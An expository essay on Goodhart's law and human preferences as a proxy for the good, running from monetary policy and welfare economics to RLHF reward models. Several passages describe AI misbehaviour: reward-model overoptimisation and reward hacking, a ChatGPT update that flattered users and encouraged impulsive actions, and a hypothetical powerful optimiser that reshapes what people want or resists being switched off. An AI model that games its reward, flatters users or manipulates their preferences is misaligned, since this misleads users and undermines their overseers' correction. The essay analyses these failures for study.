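# Human preferences as a proxy for what is good, and what they show once they have been altered

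## What preferences, goods and proxies are

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. Economists, policy makers and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use people's preferences as a measure of what is good for those people. Preferences can serve as this measure only while something connects them to the good. Habit, advertising, hardship or well-designed software can break that connection by changing what a person wants without changing what would benefit her.

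An imaginary company makes an app for learning Spanish. Every month it asks a sample of users how much they want to keep using the app, from 0 to 10, and its managers treat the average as their measure of how good the app is. For some years this works well enough, because the average rises with better lessons and falls with careless releases. Then the company adds a counter of how many days in a row each user has opened the app, with an evening reminder when the run is about to end. The counter costs £50,000 and raises the average by one point. The last set of new lessons cost £1 million and raised it by half a point, which is forty times as much per point. The managers stop commissioning lessons and look for more features like the counter.

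The users are telling the truth when they answer 9 instead of 8, because they do want the app more than they used to. Some would now rather protect a 200-day streak than spend the evening with a Spanish-speaking neighbour, though a year earlier they would have chosen the neighbour. But the users learn no more Spanish than before.

### What a person prefers, what shows it, and what is good for her

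The words "all things considered" separate a preference from a passing desire. At midnight, a user may feel a desire to open the app but still prefer to sleep because she has to get up early. If she opens the app anyway, her choice is a misleading sign of her preference.

Other people never observe the ranking itself. They observe signs of it: what a person chooses, how she rates things, what she says. Much of economics goes straight from choices to preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the standard method, in which an economist infers what people prefer from what they choose (their "revealed preferences") and then represents those preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Since people plainly make mistakes, researchers in AI usually add some noise.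 In the most common model the probability that a person makes choice *c* is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from the choice and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose two options differ by one unit of expected utility. With β at 0 she picks the better one half the time, with β at 1 about 73% of the time, and with β at 5 more than 99% of the time.

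The model lets a researcher infer the utilities that best explain many imperfect choices. But it treats mistakes as random, and many are systematic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people respond to how a question is framed, stay too close to the first number they hear, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. They also cite a more troubling result for this method, by Armstrong and Mindermann. Behaviour alone cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people act to satisfy their preferences as little as possible, even if we favour simpler explanations. Inferring preferences from behaviour therefore requires an assumption about how the two are related.

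The good is a separate matter again. What is good for a person is whatever in fact makes her life go better, whichever theory of welfare is true (on some theories, getting what she prefers is itself what makes it go better). One can also speak of what is good overall, for everyone together. In the case of the app, assume that the benefit to users lies in learning Spanish. The company can then raise its average in ways that have quite different effects on the things the average is supposed to reflect:

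| What the company does | Users' ratings | Users' preference for the app | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions better lessons | Rise | Grows stronger | Grows |
| Sends the survey just after a user wins a badge | Rise | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Adds the counter | Rise | Grows stronger | Stays the same |

The managers see only the ratings. A more careful survey would expose the badge trick, because the ratings would again match what users want, but it would not expose the counter, because users who sincerely want the app more will say so in any honest survey.

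There are two reasons to measure the good by preferences. The first is that people usually know their own lives best. A user knows whether she has a trip to Seville coming up, how tired she is after work and whether the exercises bore her, and no survey designer knows all of that about every user. The second is reluctance to impose a theory of the good. A government or company that sets out to benefit people directly must first decide what benefits them, and people disagree about that. If it gives them what they prefer, it can leave that decision to each of them.

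Both reasons are good, but both are weaker for the counter. The user's attachment to an unbroken run of days did not come from her knowledge of her own life, and a company that defers to a want it created is largely deferring to itself.

AI developers also have a more technical reason. "Human values" is too imprecise a phrase to build a machine around, whereas economics and decision theory already have a mathematics of preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace the dominance of preferences in AI research to those fields, and they object to that dominance. They argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences misses those reasons and values.

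### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a quantity that someone measures or optimises in place of the one that matters. The company's average rating is a proxy for benefit to users. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe proxies formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Let *s* be a possible state of the world, G(s) the degree to which that state meets the goal, and M(s) the value of the proxy. A "regulator", their word for whoever is steering, does not know enough to act on G and so acts on M, for instance by allowing only states in which M(s) reaches some threshold *c*. For the company, *s* includes the lessons and the users, with their habits and wants. A state can therefore meet the rule M(s) ≥ *c* because the lessons are better or because the users are keener.

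Economists and AI researchers call what happens next Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England. The British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971 and had trouble making it work. In *Problems of monetary management*, Goodhart (1975) drew the general lesson that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". McIntyre (2000) locates the statement on page 96 of *Monetary Theory and Practice* (Goodhart, 1984), which reprints the paper. McIntyre also quotes an explanation from a reference work of the time, that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If a central bank controls one type, banks can move their business into another.

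The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave a shorter wording of Goodhart's law in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is probably the version most people know, according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that measures turn bad once they become targets. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular student.

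Goodhart claimed only a tendency, and only for a regularity between two things that someone tries to exploit, whereas Strathern's sentence covers any measure without qualification. Read literally, her sentence is too strong. The company's ratings were its target for years, and they still worked tolerably well as a measure while better lessons were the main way to raise them.

Goodhart's law also applies to correlations that were genuine at first. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings. Couples buy rings before they marry, and many have children afterwards, so ring sales in April might predict births a year or so after the June weddings. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying. The correlation would then collapse, because it depended on how people behaved before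 the restriction. Steele adds that Goodhart may have overstated his case for effect. The economist Robert Lucas, who made a similar criticism of economic forecasting, accepted that forecasters could address the problem by building people's likely reactions into the analysis from the start.

Writers have since stretched the law well beyond monetary policy, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that this may have made its meaning ambiguous. They use a narrower and more useful definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. This can happen through several distinct mechanisms. The app fits the definition because ratings and learning rose together while the company worked on lessons, but stopped rising together when it found something else that raised ratings.

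### Objectives, reward functions and training on human ratings

An objective is the quantity used to score options when choosing between them. Optimisation is the search for options that score higher, and a more powerful optimiser finds them by searching more widely or more cleverly. In AI, a reward function expresses an objective as a rule that gives each step or outcome a number, and developers train or build a system to make that number large. The rule is easy to write for a chess program, where a win can score 1 and a loss 0, but there is no comparable rule for scoring how helpful an answer is to a question about a painful divorce.

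Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get round this by asking people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, describes three steps. Developers first train a model to answer questions. They then show people alternative answers to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any piece of text. Finally, they score many of the first model's answers with the reward model and adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Developers also train models on problems in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and use AI systems for some of the comparisons that people used to make.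 Lambert says the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown.

The resulting score measures what is good only indirectly. The reward model predicts comparisons, the comparisons indicate what raters prefer, and the raters' preferences stand in for what would benefit users. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Raters tend to favour longer answers and answers that agree with them. A wrong answer can win a comparison, because it only has to beat the alternative. Users may even think a model less intelligent when it replies too fast, although they want their answers sooner. Lambert lists as an open question whether the repetitive work of comparing answers shifts the raters' preferences, which the comparisons are meant to measure.

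The last gap is between the reward function and the trained system. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system does not fully satisfy even the objective its developers trained it on, so knowing the reward function is not enough to predict what the system will do.

OpenAI has described a case in which users liked a version of ChatGPT that was bad for some of them. In April 2025 the company released an update that made the chatbot flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that the update's changes, which included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group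 of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so the company released it. It began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's account does not indicate that the chatbot also changed what users wanted, which the app company did with its counter.

That company could only try a handful of devices, wait for the next survey and keep whatever worked. A superintelligent system is an AI system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, including predicting and influencing people. This definition doesn't specify the system's objective. If such a system had the company's objective, it could find ways to change what people want that no product team would think of, and the people affected might not notice any of them.

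This raises two questions. The first is what a preference still shows about the good once someone has changed the process that produced it. It may show more than the example of the counter suggests. If a user has come to love Spanish novels because of her lessons, her new preference may be a better guide to what is worth reading than her old one. The second question is what a very powerful optimiser would do if its task were to satisfy people's preferences, and changing them were easier than satisfying them as they stood.

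## How optimising a proxy makes it fail

Optimising a proxy can fail to serve the goal in several ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four variants, which often occur together. In the regressional variant, the highest proxy scores are partly due to luck. In the extremal variant, optimisation leads to unusual states of the world where the proxy and the goal are no longer related as they were. In the causal variant, the optimiser intervenes in a way that raises the proxy without advancing the goal. In the adversarial variant, someone else with different aims causes the failure.

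### Luck among the highest scores

The regressional variant needs only a proxy that equals the goal plus random noise:

M = G + noise

Suppose that the goal G and the noise are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. An option that scores 4 could have a goal value of 4 and no noise, or a goal value of 0 and noise of 4, but either would take one very rare event. A goal value of 2 with noise of 2 takes two fairly rare events, and is about 55 times as likely as either extreme. The best prediction of the goal value is therefore 2, half the score. In general, the prediction is the score multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)), so with noise of variance 3, the same score would predict a goal value of only 1.

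Suppose the app company tests each of thirty new lessons on a small group of users and keeps the one with the highest average rating. The winner is probably a good lesson that also happened to get a generous group, so its ratings will fall once everyone uses it. The company still chose well, because no other lesson had better prospects. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls the normal case "benign". As the minimum accepted score rises, the expected goal value keeps rising, even though differences in score among the top options become less informative about differences in the goal.

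Luck does more damage when some options are harder to estimate than others. Suppose someone has to choose one of ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and her estimates of them have a typical error (standard deviation) of $2. The other five would each lose her $20, and her estimates of them have a typical error of $100. None of the estimates is biased upwards or downwards, but if she picks the option with the highest estimate, she will pick a losing one about nine times in ten. On average, she will expect to gain about $99 and will actually lose about $17. With fifty losing options instead of five, she would almost certainly pick one of them, and would expect to gain about $205.

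Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Some writers on AI safety call its combination with Goodhart's law "Goodhart's Curse". A powerful system that maximises a proxy will tend to choose options that the proxy overrates, even though nobody designed it to look for errors. The errors it finds get larger as it searches more widely.

The person with ten options could protect herself by discounting the uncertain estimates. But then she relies on her figures for how uncertain each estimate is, and a wide search will also find the options for which those figures are wrong. More knowledge doesn't fix a badly defined target either. A system could learn from brain scans exactly what fits its programmers' definition of human values, and the definition could still be mistaken.

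### Extreme states, interventions and adversaries

In the extremal variant, the proxy may be perfectly accurate within the range people have observed but fail outside it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus *x* up to a boundary *a*, and G plus *y* beyond it. Someone who has only seen scores below *a* knows nothing about *y*, and optimisation then pushes the scores past *a*. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. The boundary need not be sharp, since a straight line may fit the observed range well because the true curve hardly bends there, and still be badly wrong further out.

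Both of these failures can happen when someone only selects among existing options, but the causal variant requires an intervention. A university that admits the applicants with the highest grades is selecting, whereas a teacher who raises her pupils' grades is intervening. If she teaches them more, their grades and knowledge rise together. If she changes the marks in the register, the grades no longer indicate what the pupils know. In the model, she sets M to a chosen value, and M stays at that value whatever G is. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

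A related failure occurs when someone intervenes on an intermediary, a link in the causal chain from the goal to the measure. If knowledge makes pupils confident, and examiners give confident pupils higher marks, a drama coach can raise the marks without adding any knowledge. This can happen even when the teacher and the coach know exactly how marks and knowledge were related, because their own actions end the relationship.

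Goodhart's banks are an example of the adversarial variant, since they could move their business out of whichever asset the central bank controlled. In the simple model, a regulator rewards an agent for a high score, so the agent's goal becomes its old goal plus M. The agent then looks for causes of M that the regulator has overlooked. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Others can also exploit a proxy without being rewarded for raising it. If a ministry funds whatever scores well on some index, a lobby group can attach its own projects to things that raise the index.

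### When optimisation does harm

This does not yet show that optimising a proxy is worse than doing nothing. The company that tried thirty lessons improved its app, though by less than the ratings indicated.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result about harm. They describe the state of the world by a list of features, and the person who builds the system wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one feature means reducing another. Each feature has a lowest possible value. The person writes a proxy that includes only some of the features, and the system increases the proxy's value as far as resources allow.

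According to their theorem, if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible value there. To see why, suppose some omitted feature were still above its minimum. The system could lower it a little without reducing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

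Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. This happens whichever two features the designers choose.

How bad the final state is depends on how low the omitted features can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation can push true value below any given level under two assumptions. The first is that any large enough change to the world is either infeasible or undesirable (a technical condition called compactness). The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

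Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming) criticises both assumptions. In practice, the omitted features may not be able to fall that far. Compactness also excludes any measure of value that has a lower bound, but a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth gives an example with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below 0, and resources allow any combination for which

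2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

True value is *x* + *y*, but *y*, beauty, is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. The proxy is highest when *y* is 0 and 2^x is 19, which makes *x* and true value both about 4.25. The best achievable state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, which gives a true value of about 6.64.

Suppose that the world starts at (3, 3) and that the optimiser cuts beauty only when it has to. True value then changes as follows:

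| Happiness *x* | Beauty *y* | True value *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the optimiser uses up spare resources, and the world improves. After that it gives up more and more beauty for smaller and smaller gains in happiness. If it started at (2, 2), which is worth 4, it would end in the same place, and true value would have risen by about a quarter of a unit. But it would have passed through (4, 2), which is worth 6, and stopping there would have been much better.

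Neth separates these cases by replacing compactness with two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds when every best feasible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best state, though it may still improve on the present. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then makes things worse than they are today. The example meets Minimal Balance from either starting point, but meets Actual Balance only from (3, 3).

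Neth also uses the gap between the best state and the final one, about 2.4 units here, to judge whether a proxy is worth having. If discovering and maximising true value would use up less than 2.4 units, a person should do that instead of using the proxy.

Actual Balance is plausible for the app. Users now learn some Spanish, and a version that taught them none would be worse for them, however much they wanted it. The condition is less plausible where things are already bad, as at (2, 2). Neth's result also concerns only the long run, so it can't be used to predict how soon the harm arrives. And the model assumes that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources, but sometimes it doesn't. If users became too ill to look at their phones, the company's ratings would fall, so optimising the proxy protects their health to some extent even though the proxy doesn't include it.

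Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding fixed the features the proxy omits, or letting people revise the proxy at regular intervals. In their model, suitably combining the two leads to the best state. Neth replies that this requires people to measure every feature and how much it matters, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A more modest rule is to stop optimising as soon as things get worse. Neth thinks this is promising, but it requires that people can tell when things are getting worse and that the AI system lets them switch it off.

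### Rare, very large errors

The model of a goal plus noise gave a mild result because both were normally distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how much the result depends on that assumption. They select only the options with the top scores and calculate the expected goal value of the options that remain as the selection gets stricter.

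The important property of each distribution is its tail, meaning how fast the probability falls as values get larger. It falls extremely fast in a normal distribution and less fast in an exponential one. In a power-law distribution it falls slowly, because doubling the size of an error divides its probability by roughly the same number however large the error already is.

| Goal | Error | Expected goal value as selection gets stricter |
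|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to its original average |

When a proxy's errors follow a power law, an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error, which can occur at any goal value. If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. A thicker tail in the goal makes the proxy a better guide as scores rise, while a thicker tail in the error means that higher scores eventually go with lower goal values.

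A proxy that correlates highly with the goal can therefore still fail when it is optimised. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for errors with thick tails. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

In all these cases the error is independent of the goal. When it isn't, the result can be worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero at every goal value but have their thickest tails where the goal is worst. In that case the expected goal value falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another case, in which the goal value falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the error has a thinner tail, so a thinner tail is not always safer. They add that finding out which tails real proxies have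 will take empirical work.

### Reward models under pressure

AI researchers have found in experiments that optimising a proxy can raise the true score at first and then lower it. In 2023 Gao and colleagues used a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained other reward models on its judgements and then optimised answers against these proxies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise the results in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The true score at first rose in proportion to the square root of K, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers had moved from the original model's, and declined beyond a certain point.

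Aouad and colleagues ask how that point depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the proxy. They prove, in a simplified model, that the gain in true score cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true scores among possible answers, and *p* is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and may do damage, because the data no longer support finer choices. More data raise the ceiling very slowly, by only about 41% if 2pM grows from a thousand to a million. In the paper's experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a large reward model as the judge, a formula of this shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

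The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline for methods that train a chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model, that a sufficiently capable system that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. It also proves that, if people sufficiently constrain what the system can do, maximising some proxy with much less information can still improve on the present.

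Gao and colleagues, and Aouad and colleagues, ran experiments that use another model's score as the truth. The experiments show proxies failing to match the scores of a model that stays the same and that the optimiser cannot change.

### Whether the errors must run against us

*The reverse Goodhart problem*, an online essay, points out that maximising a proxy can also serve the true goal better than the proxy indicates. If U is the proxy and V is the true goal, then a mirror goal V′ = 2U − V exceeds U by exactly as much as V falls short of it. So for every goal that does worse than U indicates when someone maximises U, there is another that does better. The essay asks what it is about human values that makes people expect them to do worse.

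Neth's example suggests an answer. Suppose the proxy is *x* + 3 and the mirror goal is *x* − *y* + 6, so that both equal the true value of 6 at the starting point (3, 3). After optimisation, the proxy is about 7.25, true value about 4.25 and the mirror goal about 10.25. But the mirror goal belongs to someone who considers beauty a nuisance. The proxy overstates true value when it leaves out things we want and those things compete for resources with the things it includes. It would understate true value if the optimiser mostly used up things we were glad to lose.

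Readers of the essay replied differently, arguing that the mirror goal's definition includes the proxy, so their correlation is unsurprising. People usually choose a proxy because it was correlated with their goal in ordinary conditions, and that alone gives no reason to expect a correlation in extreme ones. By default, the goal drifts back towards its average. Errors are sometimes favourable, however. In the essay's example, a government does the best it can for the worst-off person as a proxy for total welfare, and total welfare may rise by more than the proxy does.

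Some AI researchers object to the idea of a true goal. Nobody has a utility function written in her brain. To infer one from a person's behaviour, a researcher must decide which physical system counts as the person, which circumstances to study her in, and what to do when she says different things on different days. Different decisions yield different functions, and none is uniquely right. If so, there is no definite goal for the proxy to differ from.

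This is a good reason to distrust any exact figure for true value, but Neth's conditions do not need one. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, which may have gaps, and Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states. People who disagree about how to weigh learning against rest or friendship can still agree that an app which teaches nobody any Spanish is worse than the present one. The objection is stronger where a change is an improvement according to some candidate functions but not others, as might be the case when a user gives up evenings with friends to read Spanish novels. Even there, it should give little comfort to someone about to build a powerful optimiser, because aiming at the right target is no easier when nobody can say which of several it is.

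### Changing the person who supplies the measure

The streak counter in the Spanish app is an example of the causal variant. Before the company added it, better lessons led to more learning, which made users want the app more and so rate it higher. The counter acts directly on what users want, bypassing learning. If the company measures ratings, the preference is an intermediary, like the confidence of the pupils with a drama coach. If it measures the preference itself, the company has changed the measure directly, as the teacher does when she changes the marks. In both cases, users would have come to want the app more even if they had learned nothing. A user can also do this to herself by making a longer streak her aim instead of learning Spanish, which is an example of what philosophers call value capture.

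An inspector can expose the false marks by examining the pupils, but no honest survey of users will expose the counter. Collecting more comparisons won't help either, because it only makes the proxy follow people's preferences more closely, and here the preferences themselves have changed. The rule of stopping when things get worse is also unreliable, because the people who have to decide to stop may no longer want to.

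El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple case of this kind. A program recommends content, represented by a number, and a user says whether she would like a higher or lower number. Her answers depend partly on her original preference and partly on what the program has already shown her. The developers test the program on a model of the user that underestimates how much the recommendations change her. Across 100,000 versions of the program, test scores and real scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the best test score had a real score of 986, while the highest real score was 56,539. The real score measures how well the content matches the user's preference at the time, even if the program has changed that preference. The version that tested best therefore failed because the model misjudged how much the program would change her, not because the score penalised changing her. El-Mhamdi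 and Hoang present the simulation as suggestive, not as evidence about real platforms.

A person's preferences can change without losing their connection with the good, as they did for the user whose lessons led her to love Spanish novels. Calling the counter a manipulation of the measure also assumes that preferences are a measure of something else. If being good for a person just means satisfying her preferences, there is no separate good that those preferences could fail to track.

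## Preferences as evidence of the good and as its source

Philosophers hold two main views about how a person's preferences bear on what is good for her. On the evidential view, her preferences indicate what is good for her without making it good, as a thermometer indicates a room's temperature without changing it. On the constitutive view, satisfying her preferences, or perhaps the preferences she would have if she were better informed, is what makes something good for her.

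### Preferences as evidence

Economists who carry out cost-benefit analysis ask how much people would pay for a policy's effects. They treat these sums as signs of people's preferences, and they treat the satisfaction of preferences as welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that welfare can't be the same thing as the satisfaction of preferences, because people often prefer things for reasons other than their own interests and may prefer what is worse for them when they have false beliefs. But when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. Economists can then use those preferences without first settling what welfare is.

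Hausman developed the view in a later book. According to Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, it relies on three assumptions about a person who makes a choice:

1. She has true beliefs about the options open to her.
2. She is competent to judge which of them is better for her.
3. She is choosing for her own benefit.

Hersch gives the example of a drink laced with arsenic. Someone who meets all three conditions will not drink it. Someone else might drink it because she doesn't know what arsenic is, or because she is in such distress that she wrongly judges death to be good for her. A third person might drink it because her death is the only way to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions contains arsenic. None of these reasons for drinking it makes the choice evidence that the drink is good for the person who takes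 it.

An economist seems to need a theory of welfare to find out whether the assumptions hold, since she can hardly tell whether people are good judges of what benefits them without some idea of what does. Yet the evidential view was supposed to let her do without such a theory. Hausman's solution is to rely on platitudes that people accept whatever theory they hold, such as that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness reduces it.

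Hersch points out that where a platitude applies, the economist can use it directly without studying anyone's choices, but where none applies, as with whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, she can't use one to check that people are choosing well. Hersch's charitable interpretation is that the economist should extrapolate. If people choose well in cases where platitudes apply, she can rely on their choices in similar cases where none does, just as someone who has checked a thermometer in melting ice and in boiling water can trust it at temperatures in between.

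Sarch (2015) argues in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that the defence is still incomplete, because Hausman and McPherson need to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are in some other sense the best evidence of well-being we have.

Hersch accepts the extrapolation for the sake of argument, but objects that platitudes support other measures just as well. People can usually tell how well their lives are going, so surveys of life satisfaction are also evidence of welfare. Platitudes sometimes rule a measure out. In one experiment, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being much happier with their lives as a whole, and everyone knows that a dime makes little difference to a life. But two measures can fit the platitudes and still give different results, and then the evidential view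 gives no reason to follow preferences instead of the other measure.

One of Hersch's examples is a study of colonoscopies by Redelmeier and Kahneman. Patients' preferences had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst pain and the pain during the last three minutes, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure. Patients would therefore prefer a longer procedure, with more pain in total, if the pain tapered off at the end. The longer procedure is better by a measure based on preferences but worse by one based on the pain at each moment. A defender of the evidential view could answer that the case is settled by the platitude that more pain is worse than less. But a patient who remembers the procedure as less painful may dread her next examination less, and a doctor has no platitude for weighing that against a few extra minutes of pain.

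Hersch concludes that policy makers must adopt a theory of welfare, choose a measure for practical reasons such as ease of use, or give up trying to promote well-being. The best reply is that this is true only in hard cases. Two instruments that disagree may both still provide evidence, even if nobody knows which to trust more. People knew that steam was hotter than ice long before they had a correct theory of heat, and that knowledge was enough to identify a bad thermometer. Hausman similarly argues that anyone who knows that health, happiness and enjoyment generally contribute to welfare knows something about it, even if she can't define it.

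Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, answers that such generalities don't help in the many cases where theories of welfare disagree. He also notes that Hausman admits people often fail to meet the conditions. So the evidential view can't replace a theory of welfare everywhere, but it can be enough for a case like the Spanish app's streak counter. Few people think an unbroken run of days on an app is a benefit in itself, so an economist could discount the desire for one without settling what welfare is.

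### Preferences as the source of the good

On the constitutive view, satisfying a person's preference makes her better off than she would be in an otherwise identical situation where it was not satisfied. A preference is satisfied when the thing preferred comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied or even finds out.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover. Years later the stranger does, but Parfit never hears of it. If satisfying any of a person's desires made that person's life better, the recovery would make Parfit's life better, which he finds implausible. He therefore considers a version of this view that counts only desires about one's own life. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's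 Life Go Best"*, objects that this excludes too much. A fan's desire for her team to win is not about her own life, yet a win seems to be good for her.

Fumagalli distinguishes three versions of the constitutive view by the preferences that count:

- **Actual preferences** are the ones a person happens to have when she chooses. If she wants a drink because she thinks it is lemonade, satisfying her preference is good for her even if it contains arsenic.
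- **Informed preferences** are the ones she can form from accurate information and careful judgement about her options. They must also be reasonably consistent. For example, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C.
- **Idealised preferences** are the ones she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities.

In the informed and idealised versions, the relevant preferences are those the improved person would have for her actual self. An idealised user of the app might speak perfect Spanish and need no lessons, but she could still want the actual user to have them. Critics of the idealised version doubt that anyone so different from the user could be an authority on what is good for her.

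Fumagalli thinks the actual and idealised versions fail, but he defends the informed one. Some critics say there is no perfectly rational agent inside each of us whose preferences an economist could recover from our muddled choices. He answers that economists don't need one, and cites Bernheim and Rangel's method. They count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. If her choice varies with something irrelevant, such as how the options are displayed, they leave the ranking open unless she has demonstrably misunderstood her options. The resulting ranking is incomplete, but it is based on her actual choices.

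Suppose a user chooses an evening with her neighbour when the app's counter is hidden and an evening with the app when the counter is visible. An economist using this method would leave open which is better for her. But if the counter has changed her so much that she now chooses the app either way, her present choices are unambiguous.

A more basic objection, made by Hausman (2011) in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, is that welfare does not consist in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones. If "preference" meant a ranking of options by their expected benefit to oneself, a well-informed person would by definition prefer what was good for her. But economists use the word for a ranking that takes in everything the person cares about, which may include other people. A hungry person who knows all the facts may prefer to give her sandwich to a starving stranger. She gets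 what she prefers, but it isn't obvious that she is better off.

Fumagalli replies that most of the disputed cases are difficult for other theories of welfare too. He also argues that people who satisfy well-informed, consistent preferences tend to do better, by their own goals, than people who satisfy confused ones. This is a reason to pay attention to informed preferences but a weak argument for the constitutive view, because Hausman can accept it. If informed preferences and welfare tend to go together, the preferences are good evidence of welfare.

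Parfit discusses a harder case from John Rawls. A man wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, though he knows that he could make great progress in mathematics. On the theory that satisfying informed preferences makes a life go well, counting grass could be the best life for him. Parfit thinks it is no defence to say that real people never have such preferences, because anyone who admits that the grass-counter's life could be bad for him has given up the theory.

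Requiring preferences to be informed and consistent also doesn't rule out the counter's influence. A user might know exactly how the counter works and why the company added it, have perfectly consistent preferences, and still want to protect her streak.

### What is good: the thing preferred or the satisfaction

People who agree that preferences are the source of value can still disagree about what is valuable. In *Value Based on Preferences* (1996), Rabinowicz defends the object reading, on which the things people prefer are good, while Österberg defends the satisfaction reading, on which the satisfaction of those preferences is good.

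In *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, Van Weelden (2018) applies the distinction to one person's welfare. Ronnie wants to dance. On the object reading, dancing is good for him, and his desire explains why. On the satisfaction reading, the combination of dancing and wanting to dance is good for him. Van Weelden prefers the object reading. The two readings may agree on how well off Ronnie is, but they differ on what benefits him and why, and the dancing is what appeals to him.

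The difference becomes greater when people's preferences change. Suppose we want the rainforests to survive even in a future where nobody cares about them. McNaughton and Garrard (1996), who reviewed the paper, explain that on Rabinowicz's object reading, the forests' survival would still be valuable in that future, although it would satisfy no one. On the satisfaction reading, their survival would have no value of its own. McNaughton and Garrard object that Rabinowicz's theory is no longer about people's welfare at all. Van Roojen (1996), another reviewer, suggests a different motive for the theory. If people are the best judges of what is valuable, we should consult their judgement to find out what is. This brings the object reading close to the evidential view.

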